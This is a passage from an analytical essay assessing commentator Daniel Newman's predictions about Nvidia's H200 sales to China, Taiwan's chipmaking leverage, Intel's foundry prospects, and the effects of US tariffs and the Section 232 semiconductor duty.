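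Nvidia's sales in China were higher a year later, but still only about a third of what Newman had expected. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in the quarter to October 2026, when it was allowed to sell a much better chip than the H20. Nvidia then stopped shipping the Hopper chips to China.

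Newman made his second forecast on X in December 2025, two days after Trump's decision on the H200. He didn't believe the "narrative" that China wouldn't buy the chip. There was some political jockeying, he wrote, but China had "a better chance of keeping up" in AI with Nvidia, even if Huawei eventually built more competitive hardware. Benzinga's *Daniel Newman Says Nvidia Still Key To China's AI Ambitions* (2025) quoted the post and noted that Chinese regulators were already considering requiring buyers to explain why domestic chips would not meet their needs.

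TrendForce agreed with Newman and predicted that Chinese cloud companies and equipment makers would buy aggressively. ByteDance wanted the H200, but Beijing had approved no purchases two weeks after the decision, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The next month, The Information published *China Tells Tech Companies to Halt Nvidia H200 Chip Orders*.

Washington also caused some of the delay. By early February 2026, the State Department was holding up exports while it pressed for tighter conditions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. But Beijing was still restricting imports in November. China did not refuse the chip entirely, as the $2.4 billion shows, but Newman badly underestimated how far Beijing would go to limit purchases.

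### Needing chips and agreeing to buy them

Newman wrongly inferred what China would buy from what its developers needed. The evidence does support him on the need. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The trouble Chinese developers take to use these chips suggests they can't easily replace them.

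Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, said Beijing would rather build demand for China's own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The Emerging Technology Observatory found Chinese commentators who argued for buying the chips because Chinese companies had the ideas and the engineers but lacked computing power at scale. Beijing was considering a compromise that would attach a quota of domestic chips to every H200 order. Alibaba, meanwhile, went ahead with its own high-end AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E.

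Newman was right when he said in May 2025 that China puts itself first. He took this to mean that China would buy Nvidia chips until it had something as good. But a government that puts self-sufficiency first may also accept worse chips for several years so that its own manufacturers have customers. Beijing can see the four steps Newman describes, and it can stop the process at the first one by refusing imports, even while some Chinese companies continue to train on smuggled or rented chips.

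### If the chips help China keep up

Newman's forecast is in tension with his policy. If Nvidia chips give China a better chance of keeping up in AI, selling them narrows the lead he wants the United States to keep.

The two positions are compatible if Newman is proposing a trade-off in which China gets better AI models now but has a weaker chip industry later. Whether that is wise depends largely on timing. If the next few years decide who leads in AI, the computing power China gains today matters more than Huawei's strength in 2030. A contest lasting decades could justify accepting a smaller lead now to keep China from ever building a full rival to Nvidia. Newman's remark that protectionism gives the United States "more and more time" suggests that he also values the near-term lead, but it is a better argument for withholding chips than for selling them.

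Withholding the newest generation of chips preserves much less of the American lead if China can buy unlimited numbers of the previous one. By Counterpoint's ratio, three H200s do roughly the work of one B200, so a Chinese company with enough older chips can match the raw throughput of an American rival's newer ones. It would pay more for electricity and have to connect more processors, which makes training harder. But Newman himself said in May 2025 that China had built enough power capacity to use three times as much electricity and "still get things done".

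Newman has specified how old the chips sold to China should be, but not how many could be sold. The US licences set a limit, usually 75,000 chips per buyer. If all of those were H200s, they would be equivalent to about 25,000 B200s.

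## Tariffs, Taiwan and where chips are made

Withholding the newest chips from China makes sense only if China can't make its own, so the policy depends on who controls the factories and the machines inside them. On The Six Five in 2023 and 2024, Newman described an industry divided among three countries. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and factories in Taiwan, mainly TSMC's, make them. The factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells those machines.

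In a mid-2023 Futurum Group transcript, Newman calls the Netherlands the most powerful country in the world for the future of semiconductors, because ASML can decide who wins. "We've actually weaponized the Dutch," he says. He doesn't expect the Dutch to side with China soon, and he has since supported withholding their best machines from China.

Taiwan worried Newman more. He said American companies had created a risk by moving so much manufacturing there, and that some chip executives he had talked to assumed, almost "with hubris", that Taiwan would be fine. Almost all leading-edge chips were made there, and Beijing could decide at any time to take the island. Losing Chinese customers worried him much less, because he expected demand elsewhere to make up for a loss of 20 or 25 percent. He was right, at least about Nvidia, which has grown enormously with very little revenue from China.

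### Taiwan's newest process

By late 2024, according to Futurum Group's transcript, Newman was describing three aims for making more chips in the United States: a resilient supply chain, technological leadership and national security. He took these from the debate over the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

A TSMC factory in Arizona helps with resilience, because it could keep running if China blockaded Taiwan, but it does much less for leadership. Moorhead explained in May 2025 that some 10,000 engineers who develop TSMC's manufacturing processes work in Taiwan, so if China cut the island off, the Arizona factory could keep making existing kinds of chips but would get no new processes.

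Taiwan requires TSMC to start its newest process at home, so factories abroad get the generation before it. The industry calls this rule "n minus 1", where n is the newest generation. In Futurum Group's transcript from May 2025, Newman argued that other countries defend Taiwan largely because of its chips, so giving away the best technology without firm security guarantees would endanger the island. He expected Taiwan to give up the rule only in exchange for a long-term commitment to its defence.

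TSMC's plans fit the rule so far. The company aims to start making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). It has made them in Taiwan since the end of 2022. The Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026) reported that the Arizona site will eventually use processes up to A14, a generation TSMC is still developing. Using A14 there would still fit the rule if production started in Taiwan first.

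This doesn't prove that Taiwan is bargaining, because TSMC would probably start each process at home anyway. The engineers are in Taiwan, and new American factories take years to build. But Newman's reading explains why Taiwan would also want a law.

### Intel's missing customer

Intel is the American company that develops leading-edge processes and has factories in the United States to run them. It makes its own processors and also wants to be a foundry, a manufacturer of chips that other companies design. In May 2025 it had some outside orders but no large ones.

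Newman called this a drag on a company whose technology looked promising. He said that a high-volume order from a big designer such as Qualcomm for its next top phone chip would change "the whole trajectory of Intel's business". A foundry spends heavily before it sells anything, so one large order would help cover the cost and show other customers that the process works. He complained that Washington had not found a mix of policy and money that would persuade designers to commit.

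Moorhead agreed about the effect but said such an order would never come that way, and that Intel would have to win small orders first. He recalled Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that he would have had to choose Intel three years earlier, when Intel was struggling to get older processes working. Newman accepted that a designer can't simply move a chip from TSMC's factory to Intel's.

In Futurum Group's July 2025 transcript, Newman says TSMC can "name their price" for as long as Intel fails to win outside customers at scale. He thought Intel's 14A process might be the turning point. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel that August, which gave the company money but no chip orders. In June 2026 Brendan Burke, a research director at Newman's firm, was still asking whether an improved version of Intel's 18A process would attract outside customers.

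### From the "tightrope" to the "dumb equation"

In December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Newman predicted that Trump would walk a "tightrope" between trade pressure and the markets. He said Trump judged the economy mainly by share prices, and then by whether people felt better off. Seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, so a policy that hurt chip suppliers would also hurt the stock market.

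April 2025 went much as he had predicted. Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, with a different rate for each country, and within days suspended most of them and exempted electronics, including semiconductors. A separate 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods still applied.

Newman approved of the retreat but not of the original tariffs. In May he blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, for a "dumb equation" that had "set the whole thing ablaze". He credited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with calming the situation.

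He didn't go through the equation, but it was simple. The White House divided the US trade deficit in goods with a country by the value of US imports from it, then halved the result, with a minimum of 10 percent. In 2024 the United States imported about $116 billion of goods from Taiwan and had a deficit of about $74 billion:

74 ÷ 116 = 64 percent, and half of that is 32 percent.

This calculation doesn't measure Taiwan's own tariffs or other trade barriers. The formula produced a high rate for Taiwan because the United States has a large trade deficit with it. That deficit comes partly from the many chips and servers that American companies buy there, which Trump soon exempted.

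### TariffWatch

In the same May episode, Newman promoted TariffWatch, which he said "our team" had put together. In it, the Futurum analyst Alex Smith estimated how much the tariffs would raise each technology company's cost of goods. Newman summarized the findings as showing very little impact on Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm. Smith listed Apple, Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, HP and Lenovo as heavily exposed because they relied on factories in China. IBM was safer because imported goods made up less than five percent of its spending.

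Smith was more cautious than Newman about what this meant for chipmakers. Finished chips, which come mainly from Taiwan and South Korea, were exempt, but many go into devices that Chinese factories assemble. If tariffs make those devices more expensive, people buy fewer of them and chip sales fall too, an effect that a low score for direct costs doesn't capture.

Smith also reported gaps in U.S. chipmaking capability. The country was strong in chipmaking chemicals, advanced memory and the design of photomasks (the stencils for printing circuits). It had limited capability in blank silicon wafers, EUV lithography, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and a related bonding technique. A new wafer-processing factory doesn't fill those gaps, and chips made in Arizona may still have to go to Asia for packaging.

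Newman doubted that electronics companies would bring much production home. They had been leaving China for years, but mostly for countries such as India, Mexico and Vietnam. He thought the United States would need to offer more specific incentives and long-term guarantees.

### "Nothing burger"

By July 2025 Newman had warmed to tariffs. He said they were "basically becoming a nothing burger" and were doing more to fix the government's revenue problem than anything else he had seen in two decades. He credited them with the $27 billion federal surplus for June. He said he was "not all about" tariffs and admitted that he had been "really, really wrong" about some of the effects he had predicted, without specifying which.

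He argued that foreign companies want American customers badly enough to accept lower profits. He cited Ferrari, which he said was raising prices by about 10 percent in response to a 25 percent tariff and absorbing the rest. Consumer prices had risen only 2.7 percent in a year. But he said there was reason to wait before judging the effect on prices, because companies might still be selling goods they had imported before the tariffs.

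The June surplus was weak evidence, because quarterly income tax payments also arrive that month and one good month shows little about the year. His two points are also in tension, since somebody has to pay a tax that raises that much money, though Americans could reasonably call it a nothing burger if foreign sellers paid most of it.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in early 2026 that American companies and consumers had borne nearly 90 percent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. Newman was right that prices didn't jump suddenly, but that was in large part because American importers accepted lower margins, at least for a time.

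The revenue was also less secure than he thought. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs, which strengthened importers' claims for refunds. The ruling didn't affect duties imposed under other laws, including those on chips.

### The duty on AI chips

The chip duty comes from Section 232, the law that lets a president restrict or tax imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department began investigating semiconductors in April 2025, and Trump acted on the investigation on 14 January 2026 in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the proclamation, Commerce found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures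 only about 10 percent of those it needs.

The plan has two phases. The first, in force since 15 January while trade talks continue, is a 25 percent duty on a narrow class of advanced chips. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among them. Chips for American data centres are exempt, as are those for research, start-ups, repairs, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial uses. In the second phase, Trump may impose "significant" tariffs on chips in general, with relief for companies that invest in US production.

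The exemptions leave little to tax except chips bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as falling on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but the proclamation rules out such refunds here, so they cannot recover the 25 percent paid on H200s bound for China. Clifford (2026), in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*, linked the duty to Washington's deal with Nvidia. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects its share of the sales when the chips are imported.

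The duty has had little effect on AI companies in the United States. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao (2026) calculated that $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the country almost duty-free in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, importers would have paid up to $35.8 billion in duty. Newman had expected foreign sellers to absorb the cost of tariffs, but in this case Washington exempted most buyers.

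That could change. Commerce owed the president a review of the data-centre market by 1 July 2026 but had still not published one in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The article also cites an estimate that ending the exemption would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The estimate comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies and therefore not a neutral source. *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that the administration was then considering wider duties that would reach servers and consumer electronics.

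### Tariffs as bargaining tools

Newman said in July 2025 that he had seen the chip dispute with China from the start as "a big old negotiation". Smith also wrote that Washington was using tariffs to get countries to negotiate. The January proclamation supports this view, since it makes the broader tariffs depend on how the trade talks go. Lutnick has offered companies a similar bargain. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reported that a broad chip tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States.

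Some tariffs look more permanent. In August 2026 the White House put a 15 percent tariff and price floors on products made from polysilicon, the raw material for chips and solar panels, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026). China makes most of the world's polysilicon. A price floor mainly protects producers elsewhere, who would lose that protection if Washington traded it away.

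TSMC is the best evidence that the threats work. Its American commitment grew from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025 and to $265 billion in July 2026, for a total of 12 factories and packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the latest increase to a January trade deal with Taiwan. Under that deal, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction. Moorhead predicted this sort of exchange in December 2024, when he said more investment by TSMC could prevent tariffs.

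However, the first $65 billion, about a quarter of the total, dates from the Biden administration, which offered subsidies. TSMC also had commercial reasons to expand, because it was selling every advanced chip it could make. Tariffs probably influenced where it built and when it made announcements, but it is hard to tell how much of the spending they caused.

Investment announcements can include money that was already planned. In May 2025 Moorhead noticed that most of the $500 billion that Nvidia had promised to spend in the United States was already in TSMC's plans. On 4 December 2026, Trump attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona factory, and *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reported a new pledge that took the potential total to $365 billion. But *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (Focal News, 2026) reported that TSMC had confirmed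 the total was still $265 billion, so the extra $100 billion was probably a repeat of July's pledge.

After the ceremony, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, on companies that don't build in the United States. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) described the pressure on South Korea's two big memory-chip makers. The US Trade Representative had just proposed duties of up to 25 percent on Korean goods under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. It also complained that two Korean companies sold more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of working memory. But 안 (2026) explained in the Korean article *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* that those duties would exclude semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them.

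One of the two companies, SK hynix, is building a $4 billion packaging plant in Indiana, which would help fill a gap that Smith identified, but mass production won't start until late 2029. Its subsidiary Solidigm has cancelled two memory-chip factories in New York worth about $45 billion. SK hynix had hoped to pay for them partly with revenue from a larger plant in Dalian, China, but the US government didn't grant export licences for the American equipment it needed there. Newman wants both more factories in the United States and limits on China's access to chipmaking machines, but in this case the limits prevented two American factories from being built.
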